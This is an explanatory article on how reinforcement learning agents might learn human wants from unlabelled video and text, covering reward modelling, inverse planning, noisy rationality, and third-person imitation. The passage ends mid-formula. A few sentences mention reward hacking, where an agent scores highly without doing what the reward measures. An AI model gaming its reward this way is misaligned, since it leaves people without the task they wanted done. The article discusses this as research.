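# Learning what people want from unlabelled human video and prose

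## The proposal and the terms it needs

Learning what people want from unlabelled video and prose is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the *agent*) improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. People have filmed themselves cooking, repairing things and playing games for over a century, and have written about such activities for far longer. This record shows a good deal about what people try to do and what they think of the results, but it does not contain the numerical rewards an agent needs. Researchers try to derive those rewards, or a substitute for them, from the record, mostly without paying people to label it scene by scene.

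### Why rewards are hard to come by

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the situation, acts, and receives a reward r. Training pushes it towards behaviour that makes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible on average, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Somebody has to supply the rewards. Atari games already keep a score, and a match of Dota 2 ends with a winner, but answering email or running a business has no such built-in measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, traces part of the difficulty to the user, who understands the goal only implicitly and so cannot write it down. *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the post that announced the agenda on the forum LessWrong, relays the blunter remark that the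 real world "does not come with built-in reward functions".

Roboticists long wrote rewards by hand, one task at a time, and engineers still can. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives a typical example. A robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and its reward combines the remaining distance to the target with a test for success, which requires the bowl to rest on the plate and the gripper to be open. Each new task needs another rule, so the work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

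The alternative is to have people watch the agent and judge what it does. But a deep reinforcement learner can need weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, as Leike and colleagues point out, and nobody can judge every move. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, call dense manual annotation costly, subjective and hard to scale, especially for long tasks that allow several valid strategies. Even so, *RoboReward* (2026) reviews a line of real-robot studies that all took their training signal from either human supervision or hand-crafted functions.

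### The terms, in one kitchen

Suppose a household robot has to make coffee. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. For example, it might give 1 at the moment a full cup arrives on the table and 0 at every other moment. This rule is easy to write but incomplete, since the robot gets the same 1 whether it has wiped up the spilt grounds or left the hob on. A *reward model* also gives numbers to situations or actions, but a program learns it from data. Someone might collect a few thousand photographs of kitchens, mark each as good or bad, and fit a model that scores new ones.

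The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, such as carrying the tank to the tap when it is empty. A *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a situation if the robot follows a particular policy from then on. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that never fails, a kitchen ten steps from the finished cup has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one five steps away has a value of about 0.59. The reward in both kitchens is still 0. Unlike the reward function, which only defines what counts as getting the coffee, the value function also depends on how the robot will get it.

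Leike and colleagues base their agenda, reward modelling, on this separation. The user's feedback trains the reward model (the "What?"), and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well on it (the "How?"). The split lets people inspect the objective apart from the behaviour and later train a more capable agent on the same objective. The user also doesn't have to work out which of the robot's many small movements spoiled the coffee. The approach rests on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. That seems right for coffee, and Leike and colleagues claim it holds for many tasks, though not all.

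A *demonstration* is a record of someone doing a task. If an engineer steers a robot's arm through the motions, the record contains the actions the robot would take. A video of a stranger making coffee is a *third-person demonstration*. It shows the stranger's hands and the pot from an observer's viewpoint and contains no motor commands.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the usual procedure backwards. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and arrives at behaviour; the inverse starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. From a woman who grinds beans at seven every morning, one infers that coffee is worth the trouble to her. Russell, in *AI*, a set of lecture slides, counts the "vast amounts of evidence" about human behaviour, and about human attitudes to that behaviour, among the reasons to think that machines could learn human values. (He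 writes "value function" for what the terms above call a reward function.)

A known weakness of the inference is that behaviour alone never singles out one reward function. A reward of 0 everywhere, for example, is compatible with anything the woman does. Leike and colleagues also object that it wastes effort, since telling a machine that you want coffee at eight is much easier than making coffee at eight several days in a row so that the machine can watch. This objection is much weaker if the behaviour is already on film.

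### The proposal

In one short paragraph of their agenda, under the heading "Leveraging existing data", Leike and colleagues propose using the large volume of video and prose that people have already made. Most of it lacks high-quality text annotations, so it cannot serve directly as reward labels. They argue that it still contains a lot of useful information about human intentions, and cite Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who proposed in 2016 that artificial agents could be taught human values through stories.

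They name two ways to use the material. The first is *unsupervised learning*, which is learning from data that no one has labelled. Their examples are *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict or organise the data before it has a task, and *third-person imitation*, in which an agent learns to copy a demonstrator it sees from outside. The second is to pay people to annotate the data.

Leike and colleagues list ten approaches to five challenges, and they match existing data to only one of the five, the amount of feedback that a reward model needs. They do not offer it as a remedy for reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For that they propose other measures, including having a user keep correcting the reward model while the agent trains, which a film archive cannot do. The agenda also deals with one agent and one user, whereas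 the archive comes from millions of people who want different things. Most likely, old video and prose would supply general knowledge of what people want, and the user's own feedback would then narrow it down.

Elsewhere in the agenda, Leike and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. They raise the possibility that an agent that has already learned concepts close to human intentions, such as fairness or cooperation, might need far less feedback than one that learns everything from scratch. They also worry that a system that does not generalise the way people do may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways, and that more labels may not be enough to fix this.

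### What annotation would cost

A footnote estimates the cost of the second route. It uses Philip Peter's 2014 count of the total length of all films over 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, which was about 500,000 hours. Leike and colleagues then assume ten hours of work for each hour of film, paid at 10 dollars an hour.

500,000 hours of film × 10 hours of work × 10 dollars = 50 million dollars

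That is five million hours of work, or a year's work for 2,500 people at 2,000 hours each. An annotator has ten seconds to work on each second of film and earns just under three cents for it. This might be enough time for a rough comment on every scene, but it leaves little room for a second opinion where annotators disagree. Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the total cost.

The cost of annotation depends more on the choice of material than on the wage. Feature films are a small part of what people have recorded. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, cite a figure of more than ten thousand years of footage for YouTube alone. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, which would cost some 8.8 billion dollars to annotate at the footnote's rates.

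Labels also record only what the annotators were asked about. Zhang and colleagues observe that the same image can represent different amounts of progress on different tasks. A boiling kettle is the last step in making hot water but an early step in making coffee. If the first annotators recorded only how close the water was to boiling, training a robot to make coffee would require labelling the same footage again. So 50 million dollars covers labelling one kind of material once, with one set of questions. A large company could afford that, but the cost explains why so much of the later work avoids manual labels or has a model write them, at the risk of copying that model's mistakes.

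### What counts as unlabelled

Researchers use "unlabelled" loosely. Here, video or text is unlabelled if nobody has added actions, rewards or judgements to it for training.

In the notation of McCarthy and colleagues, a robot's log consists of entries of the form (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁), which give the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. A video clip is only a sequence of images, (s₀, s₁, …, s_T). It lacks the actions and rewards, and nothing marks what the person was trying to achieve or when the attempt ended.

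Much video and text comes with narration, a title or upvotes. Whether it counts as unlabelled usually depends on whether someone added these for the purpose of training. A man who narrates his coffee routine does it for his viewers, so the video is still unlabelled. His narration is a *naturally occurring label*, as are titles and upvotes.

| What comes with the recording or text | Who supplied it, and why | Status |
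|---|---|---|
| Narration | The person filming, to explain things to viewers | Unlabelled, with a naturally occurring label |
| Title or description | The uploader, so that people find the clip | Unlabelled, with a naturally occurring label |
| Upvotes | Readers or viewers, to show approval | Unlabelled, with a naturally occurring label |
| Activity tag ("making coffee") from the uploader | The uploader, so that people find the clip | Unlabelled, with a naturally occurring label |
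| The same tag from a paid annotator | The makers of a dataset, for training | Labelled for activity, without rewards |
| A score for how well the task went | A paid annotator, for training | Labelled with rewards |
| The order of the frames | Nobody; the camera fixes it | Unlabelled |

Upvotes come closest to a reward because they express approval, though people may upvote a coffee-making video for a joke in it rather than for the coffee. Narration and titles mostly describe what is happening, and McCarthy and colleagues describe the language that accompanies video as often sparse, coarse or noisy, where there is any. An activity tag may or may not count as a label, depending on who wrote it and why. Even a paid annotator's tag only names the activity, not how well the person did it.

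Even frame order, which looks like the cleanest case, involves some human judgement. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a team trained reward models on what they call unlabelled videos from 24 sources. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and gave them progress scores of 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0, so nobody had to watch the videos to score them. But the scores make sense only if the recording shows a success, or at least somebody demonstrating the task, so someone had to select suitable recordings. Twenty of the 24 sources are also robot datasets, and only two show people handling objects. By "unlabelled" the team meant that no person had scored the frames, a weaker condition than the definition above.

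### Three things a method can produce

A program that has processed ten thousand clips of people making coffee could produce a reward function, which scores any kitchen scene, including scenes with a robot in them. It may instead produce a *representation*, a compact numerical description of each image that differs greatly between full and empty cups but barely changes with the wallpaper. A representation doesn't score scenes, so someone still has to train a reward model on top of it, with luck from a few dozen labels instead of many thousands. Or the program may produce a policy, which takes in the current scene and outputs the next movement.

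A reward function can evaluate an outcome that nobody in the clips brought about, such as a robot brewing four cups at once. A representation can also do this once the reward model on top of it is finished. A policy cannot, because it contains only a rule about what to do next. Liang and colleagues draw the same boundary in their survey. They include a policy or a video generator only if some part of it can evaluate on its own whether the task is fulfilled. They reason that an action's probability measures how likely the action is, not whether it accomplishes the task.

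In the strict sense, then, reward learning covers the reward function and the representation on which a reward model will be built. Under Liang and colleagues' rule, the representation would not count until something built on it makes judgements. It counts here because the finished product is a scoring rule, part of which was learned from the video. If an engineer uses the same representation to train a policy by copying demonstrations, no reward learning has taken place. A value function also counts, since it is a sum of expected rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning can recover a reward function from a finished policy's behaviour, but in that case the added step learns the reward.

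Leike and colleagues note that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. An agent with a reward function can look for better ways to achieve the same goal, but it can also look for ways to score well without achieving it, which a pure imitator has no reason to do.

Much of the research on human video tries to learn something other than a reward. McCarthy and colleagues recommend policies and dynamics models (models that predict the next situation from the current one and an action) as the most promising things to learn from internet video. A robot that gets better at housework after training on such video may have learned how people move or how liquids pour without learning what the people in it wanted.

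## What video and prose reveal about intentions

A clip of a woman crossing a kitchen shows where she goes and what she picks up, but to work out what she wants, an observer has to assume something about how wants lead to behaviour. Psychologists and philosophers have long favoured the assumption that people try to get the most reward for the least effort, given what they believe about the world (Liu and Spelke, 2016). Liu and Spelke add that children explain other people's actions this way by the age of five. A machine can do the same once somebody has turned the assumption into a formula.

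### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other through a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which they call inverse planning and express with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that somebody with that goal would have acted as this person did, which comes from a model of planning. The second, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed before the person acted. Multiplying the two for every possible goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each goal.

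Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and set off on the next. They built a model of each explanation and compared all three with human judgement. In each of their first two experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, the animation paused at points along the path and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, they saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had intended at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' ratings.

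| What the model assumes about the alien | Judging during the walk | Judging in retrospect |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It has one fixed goal and may make a stop first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last row shows a crude rule of thumb that uses only the latest step, and it does almost as well as the best model. The difference comes mostly from a few mazes with a gap in the wall. When the alien walked round the wall even though the gap offered a shortcut to goal B, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the alien's latest steps fitted both. They had drawn a conclusion from a path the alien did not take, which the rule of thumb cannot do. These experiments are small and highly simplified, because the observer knows all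 the possible goals in advance, whereas the possible goals in a real kitchen are not marked.

### Noisy rationality and a cup of tea

People make mistakes, so the planning model has to allow for them. The usual way is to assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(action | R) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, and the value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one.

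Suppose someone walks past the coffee and takes tea from the far end of the room. The person gets a utility of 2 from the drink they want and 0 from the other, and the extra walk subtracts 1. Before the walk, an observer thinks the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee.

| If the person wants | Value of taking coffee | Value of walking to the tea | Chance of walking to the tea, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.2 |
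|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Coffee | 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²) = 0.05 | 0.35 |

Since the prior is even, it cancels. With β = 1, the probability that the person wants tea is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047), or 0.94. With β = 0.2, it is 0.550 / (0.550 + 0.354), or 0.61. The same walk is much stronger evidence of what a person wants if they are careful than if they are careless. The clip doesn't determine β, so the conclusion depends on how rational the observer assumes people to be.

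The effort is also evidence. If the tea had stood right beside the coffee, the probability at β = 1 would have been 0.88 instead of 0.94. Repetition can make up for carelessness. Even at β = 0.2, the probability reaches 0.90 if the person makes the same walk on five mornings and each choice is independent.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the formula far beyond walking and reaching. They treat any piece of human behaviour as a choice c from a set of options C, and add a *grounding* ψ, a rule that translates each option into courses of action that a reward function can score:

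P(c | R, C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β × R(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

When a person switches a robot off, they choose between pressing the button, which translates into "the robot stops here", and doing nothing, which translates into "the robot carries on with its plan". The robot can therefore infer that stopping was probably better than its plan. Jeon and colleagues work through ten kinds of evidence in this way. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply, so a single calculation can combine a demonstration with a spoken instruction. They derive the exponential by assuming that a person settles for options that are on average within some margin of the best; a wider margin means a lower β.

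Many of the ten kinds of feedback require a robot to be present, since somebody has to push its arm or reach for its off switch. Video and prose made before the robot existed still show people doing tasks, giving instructions, praising and blaming, and living in rooms they have arranged.

### What the camera catches

How much a filmed choice reveals about what someone wants depends on how well the learner knows the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, the learner may get them wrong and infer the reward less accurately. If someone made tea because the coffee tin was empty, the choice is little evidence that they prefer tea. A related difficulty is that the person filmed may not know all the options. Someone making tea in a stranger's kitchen, for example, may not know that there is coffee. Baker and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the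 alien in their experiments sees its whole maze.

Even a clear choice involves several levels of intention. Boria, Fabbri-Destro and colleagues (2009), in *Intention Understanding in Autism*, distinguish what a person does, such as grasping a cup, from why they do it, such as to drink. Observers judge the why from the grip and the setting. A hand on the cup's handle, for example, suggests drinking. But the person may be drinking to stay awake for a night shift, and a viewer would need footage of the shift to learn that.

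The end of a clip often shows the goal directly. People are usually competent, as Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) point out in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, so video collections lean heavily towards success. But the final frame also shows side effects. Making coffee leaves wet grounds and a dirty spoon, and a learner that sees only the final frame cannot tell that nobody wanted them.

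A failed attempt can be very informative to someone who watches it, even though its final frame is misleading. In Andrew Meltzoff's classic 1995 experiment, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object. When given the object, they tended to carry out the act the adult had attempted, even though they had never seen anyone complete it. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children*, a study of children with autism spectrum disorder, describes a later version of the task. An experimenter tries three times to drop a string of beads into a cup, misses each time, and hands the beads to the child. She does the same with a tube that should slide into a wider tube and with two cups that should stack. The child earns a point for each act completed.

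Inverse planning explains why the misses help reveal the adult's goal. An adult who wanted the beads on the table would have put them there and stopped. Three tries that all end near the rim of the cup are much more probable if the adult was trying to get the beads into the cup.

Seeing the goal can also help a child learn the method. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* tested 70 infants aged 16 months, in five groups of 14, with a toy car out of reach and a rake that could fetch it. One group saw an adult pick up the rake and retrieve the car. Another first saw her stretch towards the car in vain and heard her say that she couldn't get it. *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, an editorial that reviews work by Fagard and colleagues on such tool use, reports that infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult had first shown what she wanted.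 Cutting the failed attempts from the start of a repair video may therefore remove the most useful part.

Epstein and colleagues wanted to know whether machines could recognise failure too. They collected 20,338 clips, totalling over 50 hours, from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos, in which people fall off rafts or drive into barriers. For the whole test set and part of the training set, three paid workers each marked the moment when the action stopped going as intended. The workers mostly agreed, with a median spread of about half a second. A fourth worker marked the test clips again to provide a human score for comparison.

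| Who or what located the failure | Within 1 second | Within ¼ second |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth human worker | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Best model, pretrained on labelled videos of human actions | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Model pretrained to guess the playback speed of unlabelled video | 65.3% | 36.6% |
| A fixed guess at the middle of the clip | 53.1% | 21.0% |

Epstein and colleagues trained the playback-speed model to guess the true rate of clips they had sped up or slowed down, a task that needs no human labels. They reasoned that such a network must learn how long ordinary events take, and tempo matters to judgements of intention because somebody who drops into a chair seems more likely to have slipped than somebody who sits down slowly. They then trained a simple classifier on a limited set of marked clips. It beat the fixed guess by 12 points at the looser threshold, so unlabelled video contains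 usable cues to intention. Models had most trouble with failures caused by the environment, such as ice underfoot, or by a sudden intrusion, such as a swooping bird. These results are from 2019 and aren't a measure of current systems. A more lasting limit is that the labels record when something went wrong but not what the person was trying to do. If a worker marks the second at which a man falls off a raft, the label doesn't show whether he was trying to dive or to reach the next raft.

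Other people in the frame also provide evidence of what someone wants. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to scenes with several agents, where one may help or obstruct another who is trying to climb a hill or open a box. A helper has usually formed a view of what the other person wants, so when a man reaches past his wife and hands her the tea, the clip is evidence about her wishes as well as his. Pointing also shows what someone wants. In the bead study's companion task, an experimenter points at an object she cannot reach, holds out her hand and looks back and forth between the object and the child. Handing it over counts as understanding her. A viewer who sees the exchange learns what she asked for, even if the clip has no sound.

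### Rooms as people have left them

A scene can contain evidence of what people want even when no people are in it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it over, because someone must have cared about it to take the trouble to build it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has not watched her live there, but it finds the vase intact. For each candidate reward function R, the algorithm considers the pasts that could have led to the present room and adds up their probabilities:

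P(room now | R) = the sum of P(past | R) over every past that ends in this room

If Alice didn't care about vases, many of her likely routes would have gone straight through this one, so the fact that it is intact suggests she does care. The algorithm therefore gives broken vases a negative reward, and the robot walks round the vase. The algorithm learns much less about the carpet, because the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it.

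The method can also discover tasks. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot finds two apples in a basket near some trees. Without instructions, it infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and goes to pick more. A robot that only avoided changing things would have stood still. In a third world, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is gone. The algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes batteries, because a battery would be missing whether she had used it up or wanted to be rid of it. The robot correctly gives the train the remaining battery, even though its reward function is partly wrong.

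In a fourth world the vase stands well away from any route Alice would have taken from her known starting point. Its survival is therefore no evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot breaks it. When Shah and colleagues let the algorithm consider every possible starting point, some of the imagined routes passed the vase, and the robot left it intact. The inference also depends on how long Alice is assumed to have been acting. If she has had a hundred steps to pick apples and only two are in the basket, she can't have wanted them much.

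All of this relied on features that the researchers chose by hand and on complete knowledge of how the world works, which a robot cannot learn from one glance at a room. Lindner, Shah and Abbeel (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and reproduced particular skills of simulated bodies, each from a single observed state. Video ought to help because it shows how rooms change as well as how they look. But in a feature film, a set decorator arranged the kitchen and put the mug beside the sink because it looked right on camera.

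### What people write down

The sentence "I'd love a cup of tea" can directly express a want that the tea-drinker's walk only made probable. But the speaker may just be polite, or may be a lying character in a novel, so a learner has to treat the sentence as evidence, not proof. Writers also report thoughts, which a camera cannot film. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, counts these reported thoughts among the advantages of stories for teaching machines, along with dialogue that usually makes clear who is speaking.

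Reasons are more informative than wishes because they also apply to new situations. If someone writes that she drinks tea in the evening because coffee keeps her awake, a reader can infer that decaffeinated coffee would also do. A month of footage of her evenings might show only tea, and a robot that learned from it would have no basis for choosing a substitute when the tea ran out.

The meaning of an instruction depends on what else the speaker could have said. Jeon and colleagues discuss the order "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. They object that a person who wanted that would have asked for it. Their formula accounts for this. Suppose the robot can stand still, walk along the beach or swim, and the speaker can say either "stay where you are" or "do not go into the water". The behaviour the speaker wants is worth 2 and any other is worth 0. A robot told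 to keep out of the water might stand still or walk with equal chance, so that order is worth 1 on average to a speaker who wants either one. "Stay where you are" is worth 2 to a speaker who wants the robot still and 0 to one who wants it to walk. At β = 1, the speaker who wants it to walk says "do not go into the water" with probability 0.73, and the one who wants it still says this with probability 0.27. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, a robot given this order should put the chance that it ought to walk at 0.73, while a purely literal reading would give a half.

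Praise and blame need a similar correction. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat praise as a sign that the person preferred what happened to what they had expected, and punishment as a sign of the reverse. A traveller who calls the coffee at a motorway services surprisingly good means that it was better than she expected motorway coffee to be. A program that scored her review on the same scale as a food critic's would recommend the coffee too highly.

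Stories add consequences. Riedl suggests that a machine can treat the actions of characters as demonstrations of acceptable behaviour, and that a protagonist typically acts out the values of the culture the story comes from. One of his examples is the tale of George Washington, who owns up to chopping down a cherry tree. Villains act too, however, and often with more energy. To tell them from heroes, a reader looks at how the other characters respond and how things turn out, and a learner that copied every action in a crime novel would pick up some bad habits. (How researchers have tried to extract norms from stories is a subject in itself.)

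### The size of the record, and its gaps

Stuart Russell cites the wealth of evidence about human behaviour as grounds for optimism, both in his lecture slides and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). People have written and filmed so much that a machine could learn a great deal about what they want before anyone uses it.

The tea example supports part of this. More observations can overcome noise, and five careless mornings were nearly as informative as one deliberate one. But this worked because each morning was an independent choice that nobody had selected for the viewer, whereas what appears in prose and film has been selected. Riedl observes that people tell stories about what is out of the ordinary, so a news report of a bank robbery describes what set it apart from other robberies and leaves out what they have in common. Ten thousand such reports would leave out the same things.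 Film is biased towards what somebody thought worth filming.

Some preferences leave hardly any trace in video or prose. Shah and colleagues mention that people want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there, so an algorithm that looks for the effects of human effort would never detect this preference. Novelists rarely write about it either. People have less reason to act on a want or write about it the better the world already satisfies it, but a machine with unusual powers might disturb the very conditions that satisfy it.

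For more ordinary wants, video and prose each supply much of what the other leaves out. Riedl notes that images and video capture common sense that storytellers omit because their readers already have it, for example that things fall downwards and that people kick balls but not bricks. Video also shows how much effort an action takes. A viewer can see how far away the tea was, whereas a diarist would only write that she had tea. But the diarist can mention that there was coffee and that she thought about having it, which gives a learner the set of options that the camera missed. She can also say what she was trying to do when the beads fell, or that she wasn't trying to dirty the spoon.

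Riedl expects that machines could learn more from stories with video or illustrations than from text alone. This works best when the words and pictures are about the same event. A novel about a marriage and a clip of a stranger's kitchen may both help explain why someone makes tea for someone else, but a machine would have to find the connection itself.

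## Imitating a demonstrator seen from outside

Like any third-person demonstration, a video of a stranger pouring coffee lacks the motor commands and the robot's own viewpoint that imitation learning normally relies on. Imitation learning also normally assumes that the demonstrator and the robot have similar bodies, but the stranger has a hand and the robot has a gripper, so even a full record of the hand's movements would not transfer directly. These differences in body and viewpoint, along with differences in surroundings, are together called the *embodiment gap*.

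*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) dealt with the missing actions, the change of viewpoint and, to a small extent, the difference in body. Leike and colleagues cite it in their proposal.

### Separating skill from scenery

The method extends *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. A neural network called the *discriminator* takes in a situation and estimates the probability that it comes from the expert's recordings rather than the learner's attempts. The higher this estimate is for the situations the learner's policy visits, the more reward the policy earns. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. Once the policy visits each situation as often as the expert does, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 every time.

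Imitation learning with a discriminator fails when the expert and learner work in different surroundings. If the expert's table is grey and the learner's is black, the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly by the colour of the table. The learner then receives almost no reward however well it behaves, and it can't use the reward to work out what to change.

Stadie and colleagues therefore split the discriminator. Its early layers, F, turn each image into a list of numbers called *features*. Its later layers, E, use the features to estimate whether the behaviour is an expert's. A separate classifier, D, uses the same features to predict whether the image came from the expert's environment or the learner's. If D is accurate, the features still carry information about the scenery, so training changes F to make D less accurate, a technique called *domain confusion*. Once D is no more accurate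 than chance, E's estimate cannot depend on the scenery either, because the features are E's only input.

A single image often reveals little about skill, because a dot far from its target may have a poor policy or may have started there. E therefore receives the features of two images, one from time t and one from n steps later, which show whether the dot is getting closer to its target.

Write oₜ for the image at time t and σₜ = F(oₜ) for its features. The policy tries to maximise, and F, E and D try to minimise, the sum over all t of

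CE(E(σₜ, σₜ₊ₙ), c) + λ × CE(D(G(σₜ)), d)

The correct label c records whether the behaviour is an expert's, and the correct label d records which world the image shows. CE is the *cross-entropy*, a measure of error equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigned to the correct label. It is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and very large when it is close to 0. The first term trains E to recognise expertise and F to supply features that help. The policy increases this term by behaving in ways that E misclassifies as an expert's.

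In the second term, G passes the features to D unchanged but reverses the sign of the *gradient* on its way back to F. The gradient is calculated backwards from the error and determines how to adjust each network. The same error signal therefore trains D to identify the world and F to prevent D from doing so. The weight λ sets how strongly the reversed gradient affects F. If λ is too low, the features still contain information about the scenery, and if it is too high, F also removes information that E uses.

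After each round of these updates, the policy runs in its own environment. Its reward for each pair of images is E's probability that an expert produced them, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses that reward to improve the policy. Nobody supplies a reward by hand. Stadie and colleagues call the method unsupervised because nobody matches the learner's views to the teacher's.

But the method does use labels. The learner needs recordings of both failures and successes from the expert's world, and it needs to know which are which. Stadie and colleagues explain that this gives the discriminator enough signal. This follows from the objective. If every recording from one world showed an expert and every recording from the other showed a novice, the expertise label c and the world label d would be identical, so erasing whatever predicts d would also erase whatever predicts c. Including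 failures from the expert's world makes the two labels differ. Such failures are easy to collect in a simulator by running an untrained policy. With internet video, somebody would have to find failed attempts in much the same surroundings as the successes and label them. Compilations of "fail" videos are already labelled by their titles, but they rarely include matching successes.

### A dot, an arm and a pendulum

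Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simple tasks in a physics simulator, using images of 50 by 50 pixels. A dot had to move to a target, an arm with two joints had to touch a target, and a pendulum had to balance upright. For the dot and the arm, the expert's camera stood about 40 degrees away from the learner's, and the target had a different colour. The expert's arm also differed in length from the learner's, the only difference in body across the three tasks. For the pendulum, only the colour of the pole changed. The method failed when they also moved the pendulum's camera. They attribute this to the lack of a target, which left too little information in the features once F had removed the scenery.

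The learner reached reasonable policies on all three tasks, though training was unstable at first. Stadie and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. Domain confusion was essential on every task, while the second image helped only marginally. No single gap between the two images was best everywhere, and they chose four steps. As the cameras moved further apart, performance fell roughly linearly on the dot task and varied more erratically on the arm task.

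They also compared the method with three alternatives. The benchmark was an ordinary reinforcement learner with the true reward and full knowledge of the situation. A learner that saw demonstrations from its own viewpoint did better than the third-person learner, as expected, but the third-person learner was still competitive. The third alternative, a policy trained from the expert's viewpoint and then used unchanged from the learner's, failed badly.

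So a program can ignore a change of camera that would otherwise ruin imitation. But the tasks were much simpler than those in a real kitchen. The expert and learner had nearly the same body, each scene contained one moving object, and the recordings showed little besides the task.

### When a correspondence can be found

Stadie and colleagues offer no guarantee that the features will match the right situations. In *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, Zweig and Bruna (2020) worked out when such a match is possible in an idealised case. They assume that the two worlds are *isomorphic*, meaning that each situation in one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the same actions lead to corresponding situations with the same probabilities. Their example is a video game on two monitors, one brighter than the other. The learner is given complete information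 about the game on the first monitor, including the expert's policy, but is not told which screens on the second monitor correspond to which on the first.

Suppose the learner can watch the expert play on the bright monitor but can't see the key presses. A matrix M can record the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the expert's play. If shuffling the names of the situations left M unchanged, several correspondences would fit and the learner could not choose between them. Zweig and Bruna show that if M is far enough from any such symmetry, an algorithm can recover the correspondence. The number of observations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of situations, provided the other properties of M stay the same.

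The guarantee is loose. The algorithm may mismatch every situation that takes up less than a fraction t of the expert's time. The imitation loss (0 is perfect) is then at most 2t|S| / (1 − γ)², where |S| is the number of situations. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 situations, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires t to be under one in two million.

Imitation is harder when the learner never sees the expert act in the learner's own world and can only experiment there. This is closer to the situation of a robot with a film of somebody else's kitchen. Zweig and Bruna construct a world with two states that differ only in their probability of leading to a certain ending, which is ½ + ε for one and ½ − ε for the other. The expert always heads for the first. To find out which of its own two states corresponds to that one, the learner needs a number of trials proportional to 1/ε², so halving the difference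 quadruples the trials needed. An agent that wanted a particular ending would lose little by picking the wrong state, since both lead to that ending almost equally often. The imitator has to identify the right state because it is copying the expert's choice without knowing the reason for it.

Real images make the problem easier in one respect, because a tap looks like a tap in both the demonstrator's kitchen and the robot's, while Zweig and Bruna's situations have no appearance. But a hand can take positions that a gripper can't match, so the two worlds are not isomorphic. Zweig and Bruna concede that their assumption of isomorphism is too strict in general.

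### From the simulator to phones and YouTube

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, moved to real video with a different way of discarding the viewpoint. Two people with smartphones filmed the same action at the same time, one of them wandering around it. A network f then learned to turn each image into 32 numbers, so that two images from the same moment lay closer together than two images from different moments of the same recording:

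‖f(anchor) − f(same moment, other phone)‖² + margin < ‖f(anchor) − f(other moment)‖²

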